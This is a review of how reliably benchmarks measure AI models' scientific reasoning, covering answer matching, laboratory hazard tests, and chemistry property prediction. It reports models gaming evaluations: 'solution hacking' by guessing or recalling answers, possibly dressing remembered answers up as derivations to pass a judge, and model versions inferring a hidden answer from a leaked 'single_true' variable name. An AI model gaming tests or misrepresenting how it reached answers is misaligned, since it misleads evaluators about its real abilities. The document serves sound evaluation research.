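This is good evidence that matchers can compare answers as well as people can. It doesn't show that the resulting grades are correct, because the human graders also relied on the reference answers, and even a perfect matcher would reproduce any errors in them.

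### Lower scores and changed rankings

Without answer options, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by over 20% across models, and the best of the 17 models tested scored 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date. The researchers think the drop suggests that benchmarks which look nearly solved can still measure progress.

Not all of the fall in scores comes from clues. A model that can produce the answer to 60% of the items and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score 70%, so blind guessing would account for ten points. The options also help in a more legitimate way, by exposing mistakes. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question first, then start again or examine each option if their answer isn't listed. A chemist could notice a calculation error the same way. Recognising an answer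 is also often easier than producing it, even in a test without any clues.

Removing the answer options also changed the models' rankings. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for conversation, where users don't provide answer options.

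The change in ranking under answer matching does not necessarily conflict with Balepur and Rudinger's contrast sets, on which the ranking of 12 models hardly changed. Those models still chose between options, and only the usefulness of clues differed. Answer matching removes the clues but also requires models to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Models may differ in how well they do each, so a fall in ranking is weak evidence that a model had relied on clues.

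Removing the answer options made the whole evaluation cheaper than multiple choice when Llama 4 Scout was the matcher, the model that compares each response with the reference answer. Models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and this cost more than running the matcher.

### Questions that need their options

The question about basic solutions at the start of this report can't be used for answer matching as it stands, because "Which of these compounds" refers to nothing without the options. "Name a compound that gives a basic solution" has too many right answers, and a matcher given the reference answer "sodium acetate" should reject sodium carbonate, which is also correct. "Is a sodium acetate solution acidic, neutral or basic?" has one right answer but again offers three options. Asking for the pH of a 0.1 mol/L sodium acetate solution at 25 °C works because there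 is one answer, about 8.9, but it also tests whether the model can do the calculation.

Many MMLU-Pro questions depend on their answer options. DeepSeek v3 rated how well the questions could stand without them, and only about 5,500 of 12,000 met the researchers' threshold. Human graders then rejected 38% of a sample of these, so probably only about 30% of the benchmark is usable without rewriting. This estimate is rough because the researchers balanced the sample by subject.

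Law, history and psychology lost a larger share of their questions than subjects with numerical answers, such as chemistry. Within chemistry, the same selection would probably favour calculations over questions that ask for a comparison or the best explanation. A free-form chemistry score may therefore reflect a narrower range of chemistry than the multiple-choice score it replaces.

An item with several right answers can stay if its author lists them all. For some tasks, though, comparing a response with the listed answers is harder than checking directly whether it is correct. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network with a certain property, where testing for the property may be easy but deciding whether two large networks are the same can be very hard. The problem is milder in chemistry, where two different SMILES strings can denote the same molecule. A program that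 compares structures would be safer there than a language model that compares strings.

Chandak and colleagues tried DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matchers and found no significant changes in the rankings, nor any sign that a matcher favoured its own responses. But they did not test models that try to fool the matcher. Their instructions to the matcher allow a response to contain more than the reference answer, which could reward a model for listing several candidates. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with a matcher raises suspicion. Answer matching also checks only the final answer, which a model can still reach by guesswork or recall.

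### Formats in laboratories' hazard tests

AI companies use biology and chemistry tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and parts of LAB-Bench, a large multiple-choice benchmark, among the public tests these companies use most. The companies' 2026 *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models, still include multiple-choice questions, but often in a stricter form or alongside tests with written answers.

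OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of each kind for practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold in the table is a level of expert performance that OpenAI uses as a warning sign.

| Test | Format | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 items | Select every true statement | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 items | Choose one of four options | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
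| ProtocolQA, 108 items | Short written answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 items | Short written answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Each virology item has four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. Clues can still help with single statements, but a model that relies on them needs them to work for every statement in the item. If a model judges each of five statements correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, it gets the item right with probability *a*⁵. An *a* of 0.74 gives 22%, the average score of human experts on this test, and 0.89 gives 56%, about Astra's score. Under these assumptions, all-or-nothing marking turns a difference of 15 percentage points on single statements into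 one of 34 points on whole items.

ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, was originally multiple choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its items as short-answer questions, which it describes as harder and more realistic. The rewritten version is the only one of the four tests on which Astra scored below the threshold. The written format probably doesn't fully explain this result, because Astra passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers.

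On the tacit knowledge test, refusals probably affect the result more than clues do. Astra got 38 of 60 items right and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get an upper limit, since a model may well be able to answer items it refuses, so the true score could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench because models may be scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

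Clues can also come from the software around a test. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did. This was meant to be hidden, but some intermediate versions of the model inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". That information raises the chance of a correct random guess from 1 in 31, the number of possible non-empty selections, to 1 in 5. The leak did not inflate Astra's final result, which was 0%, but OpenAI gives it as a reason for retiring the test.

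Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes VCT as its only multiple-choice hazard test. The model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. When Anthropic updated the software that runs VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful, and with about 320 items the standard error is nearly 0.03. The card's other evidence includes long virology tasks, trials in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and design problems based on unpublished data. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

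The automated tests in both system cards are about biology. OpenAI gives biology priority because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses its biology results as indicators for chemistry too. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on specialists who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. Ratings like these avoid the problem of clues in answer options, but with so few raters and so much disagreement, they measure the model's chemistry ability very imprecisely.

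## Correct final answers reached by invalid methods

Answer matching removes the multiple-choice options, but it still compares only final answers. Suppose a question asks for the solutions of x² − 7x + 12 = 0. One student factorises the equation. Another tries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and finds that 3 and 4 work. Both write "3 and 4" and get the mark. The same can happen with harder questions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the olympiad problem set IMO-Bench, warns that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

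### What counts as solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this behaviour *solution hacking*. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability under test with a shortcut that experts would not accept for that item. They apply the definition through three criteria:

1. The shortcut replaces a step that the item's author meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
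2. The method bypasses the ability under test. A valid method that differs from the reference solution is fine.
3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer. It shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

Unlike a mistake that happens not to affect the final answer, a hack may contain no wrong steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake, in which a model calculates x = −5 instead of 5 but is marked correct because the question asks for |x|. In practice, hacks and mistakes overlap. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary checker for faulty steps on solutions with correct answers, it flagged 85% of the hacked ones and 53% of the clean ones.

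Whether a technique is a hack depends on how the solution uses it. Two chemistry solutions from the same paper both identify a metal salt by testing candidates. In the clean one, the model first used the data to derive an equation relating an unknown molar mass to that of the metal. It then tried iron, checked all the stated conditions and used the equation to rule out other metals.

In the hacked one, the model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate, Tl₂SO₄, and then checked that the salt is 81% thallium by mass:

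2 × 204.4 / (2 × 204.4 + 96.1) = 81.0%

The answer is correct and fits the number, but the model never calculated the percentage of thallium in thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had no grounds for rejecting them. Some other compounds come much closer to the number. Thallium nitrite, TlNO₂, is 81.6% thallium, and a model that recalled it first might have attributed the difference to rounding.

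The paper's main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number *N* and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is *N*. The model took the sixth root of *N* (about 200,162.3), tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product equaled *N*. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three criteria, because a local search replaced the intended number theory and the model checked only that the product matched.

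The third criterion doesn't seem to apply. Every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so six primes that multiply to *N* must be the answer, and checking their product is a complete proof. The search range was well chosen because the sixth root of *N* has to lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes, and primes of this size are about 12 apart on average. If the solution is a hack, it's only because the problem's author wanted another method.

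The second criterion is also hard to apply, because models often solve problems in ways that people don't. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) grouped solutions to competition problems by technique. On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions used a technique missing from the human solutions the researchers had collected. That collection was incomplete, so the techniques may not be new. But a judge expecting a particular derivation could easily mistake such a solution for a hack.

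### How the researchers measured it

Ren and colleagues built an automatic judge and compared it with human experts.

1. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A first version of the judge, a single model with a long prompt, marked each solution as hacked or clean.
2. The researchers drew 300 of these solutions, 107 that the first judge had flagged and 193 that it had not. They chose the mix deliberately to get enough hacks to study.
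3. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field labelled the solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each solution had one expert, who later reviewed their own labels.
4. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 180 of the solutions and kept 120 for a final test.

The final judge is a panel of the same three models. It receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and flags a solution if at least two models label it a hack. No model judges its own work, so the panel flags a member's solution only if both other models label it a hack.

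The paper reports that the panel then judged 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The problems came from competition-level sets, including IMO-Bench, and from Humanity's Last Exam. For comparison, the panel judged 603 solutions to easy textbook problems.

### How often it happened

| Problems | All subjects | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 39.4% |

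These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct answer. The 37.4% therefore measures how often models tried a shortcut on the hardest problems, and most of those attempts may have reached wrong answers.

Some of the rise comes from the choice of models, because the researchers gave the textbook problems only to strong models. With only the strongest current version of each model family included, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. The paper's overall rate of 33.2% for the two harder sets equals the average of the six models tested first, which include the three weakest, while the average over all eleven is 28.6%.

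Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. It was 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems whose answers are formulas, and 42% on the mathematics items of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers suggest this is because an integer is easier to search for than a formula.

The panel attributed 60% of the chemistry shortcuts to guessing an answer and checking it, as in the thallium case, while 66% of the physics shortcuts involved a guessed or remembered formula. In one physics solution, a model that was stuck on the shape of a hanging elastic rope wrote "let's recall known fact" and gave the correct curve, a parabola, with a two-line justification. These percentages are rough because the first judge and the experts often disagreed about the type of shortcut, even when they agreed there was one.

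### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

The more useful figure for interpreting a score is the share of correct answers that were hacked. *Derivation-adjusted accuracy* counts only answers that are both correct and judged free of solution hacking:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the items correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%.

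| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Chemistry solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% | 19% |
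| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | 66% |

The share of correct answers flagged ranges from 8.2% to 44.1% across models, with an unweighted average of about 19%. The highest figure is based on a few dozen correct answers from GPT-4.1, an old model that the researchers included as a weak reference.

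GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy but comes third on adjusted accuracy. I wouldn't read much into the reordering, since each of the leaders' scores has a standard error of two to three percentage points. The comparison also favours the panel members, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a flag against one of them requires two votes out of two, while a flag against any other model requires two out of three.

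Ren and colleagues avoided that second problem by using one outside judge for each family when they compared versions within it. The share of solutions flagged fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50.3% with version 4.5 to 20.4% with version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8.

They conjecture that training is the cause. If training rewards a model whenever its final answer is correct, a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, and guessing is always better than giving up. This is plausible but doesn't by itself explain why newer versions mostly hack less. Testing it would require training the same model with and without rewards for the method.

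### Are the rates lower bounds?

The panel missed 40 (39%) of the 103 solutions that the experts called hacks and flagged 32 (17%) of the 190 that they called clean. The published counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues call all their rates conservative lower bounds.

This doesn't follow from the counts alone. The fewer hacks there are, the fewer the judge can miss, and the more clean solutions there are for it to flag by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If the true share of hacks is *t*, a judge with these error rates will report

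0.612*t* + 0.168(1 − *t*)

| True share of hacks | Hacks flagged | Clean solutions flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 30.1% |
| 50% | 30.6% | 8.4% | 39.0% |

The two kinds of error cancel out when 0.388*t* = 0.168(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.388) = 0.30. When fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks, the judge overcounts them. It undercounted them in the experts' sample only because the researchers had filled that sample with suspicious solutions, which raised the share of hacks to 35%.

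For nine of the eleven models, between 8% and 24% of correct answers were flagged, a range in which flagging would overcount invalid methods. For GPT-5.5, 21.0% were flagged, but the formula gives a true share of about 9%. That would raise its adjusted accuracy from 38.0% to 43.6%, and the flagged share would not be a lower bound on the true share.

All this assumes that the error rates from the experts' sample apply elsewhere, and there is good evidence that they don't. If the judge flagged 17% of clean solutions everywhere, it would have flagged about 100 of the 603 textbook solutions, but it flagged only 13. The false-alarm rate could still be higher on hard problems, where clean solutions are longer and harder for a judge to follow. But the panel flagged only 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 11.0% of Kimi K3's, which would be very unlikely if the false-alarm rate were 17%.

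The sample itself probably made the false-alarm rate look too high. About 36% of its solutions had a flag from the first judge, so it contained an unusual number of clean solutions that look like hacks. Ren and colleagues correct for this in an appendix:

true share = (share flagged × share of flagged solutions that are hacks) + (share not flagged × share of unflagged solutions that are hacks)

For chemistry, the first judge flagged about 21% of the three panel members' solutions. The experts confirmed 46.4% of its flags and found hacks in 29.6% of the solutions it had passed. The formula gives 0.21 × 46.4% + 0.79 × 29.6% = 33%. The paper applies the formula to each model separately and reports about 38%. The same correction raises the rate for physics from about 13% to 22% and for mathematics from 31% to 37%.

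This supports the claim much better than the raw counts do, because it doesn't depend on how many suspicious solutions went into the sample. But it covers the first judge, three models and all solutions, while adjusted accuracy depends on the final panel's errors on correct answers. There is no such correction for those errors.

The comparison with expert labels did not test the flagging rule used for the other eight models. The experts labelled only solutions by panel members, which had two judges each, and both had to agree on a flag. Three judges assessed each solution by the other models, and any two could flag it. This looser rule flags everything the stricter one does and sometimes more, so it should miss fewer hacks and raise more false alarms.

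A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures accuracy with *Youden's J*. For a judge that looks for hacks, J is the share of hacks it flags minus the share of clean solutions it flags. A judge that flags at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The judges in Fiedler's study marked biology answers as right or wrong. One of them, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's.

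For the three models the experts checked, solution hacking on hard problems is probably at least as common as reported. The reported rates for the other models, and the reported share of correct answers affected, could be too high or too low.

### Weak agreement in chemistry

The panel agreed with the experts on 79.6% of the mathematics solutions, 81.6% of the physics solutions and 64.9% of the chemistry solutions. In chemistry, a judge that called every solution clean would have done slightly better, agreeing with the experts 67% of the time. The published chemistry percentages correspond to 97 solutions, of which the experts called 65 clean.

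The panel flagged 14 of the 32 chemistry hacks and 16 of the 65 clean solutions, so Cohen's kappa and J are both 0.19. The standard error of J is about 0.10, so the data can't quite rule out that the panel was flagging chemistry solutions at random.

The likely reason is that spotting a hack in chemistry requires doing the chemistry. To see what was wrong with the thallium solution, a judge has to think of the carbonate and the nitrate and work out their mass fractions. Ren and colleagues found that their first judge tended to pass solutions in which a model recalled a compound and then wrote a verification that reads like an analysis.

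The experts' own labels are stronger evidence that chemistry hacks exist, but only one chemist labeled each solution, so it is unknown how often two chemists would agree. Ren and colleagues also put the share of faulty problems at about 3%, and in two cases an impossible problem made an honest attempt look like a hack. The true share may be higher, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports discarding 86 of 202 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam as faulty.

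The chemistry column in the table of models is therefore weak evidence of which model hacks more. The gap between 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% for GPT-4.1 is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the difference between 27% and 31% is no evidence that one model hacks more than the other.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

A model that could have derived the answers it guessed should derive them when guessing is forbidden. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three panel models using four versions of the instructions, with 1,008 solutions for each. One version lists forbidden shortcuts. Another states that an answer gets no credit unless the reasoning proves it correct. A third is similar but allows an exhaustive search where that is the proper method. The strictest requires the model to name its method in advance and then label each key step as derived or guessed. All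 four let the model say that it cannot solve the problem rigorously.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Proof, with search allowed where proper | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Proof that the answer must be right | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
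| Method named first, steps labelled | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts and that the models had little hidden ability to derive those answers. The first conclusion is roughly right, since 4.8 of the 8.2 points were answers of the kind the judge flags. The other 3.4 were answers of the kind it accepts, so the instruction also reduced the models' good solutions by about a tenth, which the milder versions did not do.

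The fall in flagged solutions, from 22.3% to 6.9%, is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote the instructions and the judge's prompt from the same expert labels, so the instructions describe fairly precisely what the judge is prompted to check. A model could comply by deriving more of its answers, or by presenting remembered answers as derivations. This judge is especially likely to miss the second, because it tends to accept text that looks like a derivation.

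The chemistry results look different when measured by accuracy and abstentions, which don't depend on the judge. With the list of forbidden shortcuts, the models abstained on 21.3% of the chemistry problems, yet their accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.3% (from 68 to 72 correct answers out of 183), a difference well within noise. If forbidden shortcuts had supplied much of the chemistry score, accuracy would probably have fallen, unless the models kept using them. The strictest instruction lowered chemistry accuracy to 28.4%, with abstentions on a third of the problems.

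The option to abstain may matter less for weaker models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) told open-weight models they could abstain when asked for sources, but they almost never did. Naboulsi attributes the difference from Ren and colleagues' results to the models, which were much smaller than those Ren and colleagues tested.

### When a shortcut is a fault

One objection is that scientists search, guess and recall all the time. A chemist who sees a thallium salt may well think of the sulfate first, and a mathematician may run a numerical search before attempting a proof. Knowing which candidates to try is part of their expertise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call shortcuts invaluable in practice but say they get in the way when the aim is to measure reasoning. Their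 example is a question about whether two colours are enough to colour a network so that no linked points match. Anyone who knows the theorem that this is impossible exactly when the network contains a loop of odd length can answer with very little reasoning.

When a model finds a correct answer by search, its score is evidence that it can find correct answers to similar problems, but not that it can carry out the derivation.

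I think it also matters a lot which of the three criteria a solution fails. The search for six primes proves its answer, so it counts against a model only if the claim is about the model's ability to use some other method. The thallium solution does not prove its answer, so a chemist who relied on it in the laboratory, without a reference answer, would not know whether the salt was the sulfate. That is a weakness under almost any claim about scientific ability. Derivation-adjusted accuracy deducts the same amount for both, so separate counts would be more informative.

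Problem authors have also distinguished valid solutions from the ones they intended. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI designed to resist guessing. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who judged both solutions valid but noted numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but probably not the one the author meant to test.

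There is also evidence that models can do the derivations. In 2025, Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, an early reasoning model, on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. The model solved most of those thirteen problems properly, but in a substantial minority it skipped part of the intended reasoning, for example by using a conjecture without trying to prove it.

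Newer models do much better when told they have to justify their answers. Petrov and colleagues gave credit on 382 competition problems only if the final answer was correct and a second model found the written solution complete. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3%. The second model correctly judged 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions, so the scores could be off by a few points, but lucky guesses can't explain them. These were high-school competition problems, so the scores don't show that the same models derive their answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

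Chemistry benchmarks can give marks for the steps of a solution instead of judging whether it is a hack. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) splits competition-level problems into linked subquestions and grades each one point by point, with partial credit. A model that recalls a compound without working it out then earns only the points for naming it, provided the marking scheme also gives points for ruling out the alternatives. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.2% when it had to solve each problem in one go, and 28.8% and 30.4% in two versions where it took the subquestions one at a time. But whoever writes the marking scheme must decide in advance which steps deserve marks, and a valid but unusual solution may not contain them.

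## Shortcuts in molecular strings and chemical datasets

Chemistry benchmarks can contain clues beyond the wording of their questions. In SMILES, which writes molecules as text strings, heavier molecules usually have longer strings. Each molecule in a database was also made by some laboratory for a purpose. The length of a molecule's string, or who made it and why, can help a model predict a property without using the chemistry that the test is meant to measure.

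Researchers can expose such a clue by altering the task so that the clue no longer helps. They can also build a *proxy model*, which receives only information that should be irrelevant, such as who made a molecule. If the proxy scores as well as the original model, that information could also explain the original model's score.

### Molecular weight from the length of a string

*Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (Joe, Song and Chang, 2026) tested seven language models on *in-context learning*, or learning from solved examples in the prompt without further training. The models predicted molecular weight from SMILES almost perfectly. The study also included 56 tasks with mathematically transformed target values. Under nonlinear transformations, the language models did worse, and conventional machine learning methods, which declined less,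 overtook them.

Joe and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to shortcut cues. Four familiar molecules show how much the string gives away:

| Molecule | SMILES | Characters | Letters | Letters × 14 | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | 18 | 11 | 154 | 151.2 |
| Aspirin | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | 21 | 13 | 182 | 180.2 |
| Caffeine | `Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O` | 26 | 14 | 196 | 194.2 |
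| Ibuprofen | `CC(C)Cc1ccc(cc1)C(C)C(=O)O` | 26 | 15 | 210 | 206.3 |

Counting 8 daltons per character gives estimates within about 7% of the actual weights. Counting 14 daltons per letter and ignoring the other characters gets within 2%. The letter count works because each letter in these molecules' strings stands for a non-hydrogen atom, which together with its hydrogens weighs between 12 and 17 daltons. Both estimates fail for molecules with heavier elements. Bromobenzene, `Brc1ccccc1`, has 10 characters and weighs 157 daltons, almost twice the character-based estimate of 80.

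Counting letters is a crude version of the correct method, adding up the atomic weights, so a high score can't show which of the two a model used. Some evidence suggests that models don't count exactly. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that language models' errors in counting atoms and bonds tend to grow with the true number. Rough estimates would produce this pattern, but a model that counts one atom at a time and sometimes slips would also make more errors on long strings.

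Transforming the target value can break its link with string length. In an invented example, the target is (*M* − 180)²/100, where *M* is the molecular weight. Paracetamol then has a target of 8.3, aspirin 0.0, caffeine 2.0 and ibuprofen 6.9, so the value no longer rises with string length. A model has to work out the new rule from the examples.

The drop on such tasks shows that near-perfect scores on the untransformed task were poor evidence of learning from examples, which the study set out to measure. Conventional methods did better on the transformed tasks, so those tasks were still learnable. The drop doesn't show that the models were unable to calculate molecular weight, because even a chemist with a perfect calculator for *M* might fail to guess the transformation formula from a handful of examples.

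### Testing for recall

Molecular weight is easy to calculate, but most useful properties are not, and for those a model might simply remember the published value. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tried to separate recall from learning. They tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on three public datasets from before 2018:

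- *Solubility*: how much of a compound dissolves in water, for 1,128 compounds.
- *Lipophilicity*: how a compound divides between an oily solvent and water, for 4,200 compounds.
- *QM7*: the calculated energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms, for 6,834 small molecules.

They first asked for values without giving any examples and compared the predictions with the recorded values digit by digit. If the recorded value is 2.47, a model that has memorized it will produce all three digits. A model that estimates it roughly may get the 2, but then has only about a one in ten chance of also getting the 4.

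| Data | Second digit right when the first was | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 11% | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity | 12% | 0.39 |
| QM7 | 18% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral potency, published after the models' training | 9% | 0.37 |
| Boiling points from Wikipedia | 82% | 0.88 |
| Standard atomic weights | 100% | 1.00 |

The correlation is Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when predictions and true values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The second digits of QM7's energies are unevenly distributed, which makes coincidences more common and helps explain the high figure of 18%. For the third digit, the figure fell to 8%.

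This is good evidence against word-for-word recall of the three benchmarks, because the same check easily detected recall of boiling points and atomic weights. It doesn't rule out less exact memorization, as Busch and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model could have learned that compounds with a certain chemical group dissolve poorly without memorizing any particular solubility value.

### Hiding the molecule by degrees

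The main experiment put 1,000 solved examples in the prompt and hid more information at each level. The researchers could name the property or call it just a "molecular property", and they could reverse the sign of the values and rescale them to run from 0 to 100. At the last two levels, the prompt did not mention chemistry, and a substitution code replaced every atom symbol and punctuation mark in the SMILES strings. This code disguises a molecule more than rewriting it as a different valid SMILES string does, because the result no longer looks like SMILES. The table gives the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall.

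| Property described as | Values | Strings | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own name | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Its own name | Transformed | Original | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| "Molecular property" | Transformed | Original | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| "Sample property" | Original | Coded | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
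| "Sample property" | Transformed | Coded | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Each correlation comes from only 150 test molecules and two runs, so small differences mean little. The drop on lipophilicity is much larger than the noise, with 95% intervals of 0.62 to 0.81 for the highest correlation and 0.22 to 0.48 for the lowest. The correlation fell for eight of the nine models on this dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation barely changed on solubility and didn't get worse on QM7.

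Busch and colleagues suggest that performance that holds up under blinding indicates robust reasoning, and that a collapse indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. Their own results cast doubt on both claims. The code prevents a model from using anything it knows about chemistry, including the legitimate knowledge that a chlorine atom usually makes a molecule more lipophilic. A chemist given coded strings would do worse too. Since the digit check found no sign of recall, performance on lipophilicity seems more likely to have fallen because the model could not use its knowledge, and Busch and colleagues say much the same elsewhere.

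A high score on coded strings need not involve much reasoning either, because the code preserves each string's composition. If `C` always becomes `Q`, ethanol still has two of one symbol and one of another. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, which is related to the keyword classifier but predicts a number, to the character counts of each string. With 1,000 examples it reached a correlation of 0.89 on solubility, 0.40 on lipophilicity and 0.90 on QM7. No language model clearly beat it on fully blinded data. Character counts work well on solubility and QM7, the same two datasets on which scores held up under blinding.

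There is better evidence of learning in a further control on solubility. The researchers rescaled each value to a number *u* between 0 and 1, then replaced it with

50 × (sin(4π*u*) + 1)

Values of 0.1 and 0.6 both become 97.6, while 0.3 becomes 20.6, so knowing a compound's solubility hardly helps in predicting the transformed value. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.75. A conventional method that averages the values of the most similar molecules fell from 0.81 to 0.49. These results seem to conflict with Joe and colleagues' finding that conventional methods handle nonlinear transformations better. One likely reason is that Busch and colleagues gave the models far more examples. They also used a different property and a different conventional method for comparison.

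Blinding also works only if it is thorough. Busch and colleagues tried it on the Wikipedia boiling points, which the models clearly remembered. When the prompt named the property, 61% of predictions matched the first three digits of the boiling point. Hiding the name reduced this only to 51%, presumably because the example values made the property obvious. When the researchers transformed the values but still named the property, 10% still matched, since the stronger models could recall a boiling point and then work out the rescaling. Matches fell below 1% only when the researchers also coded the molecular strings.

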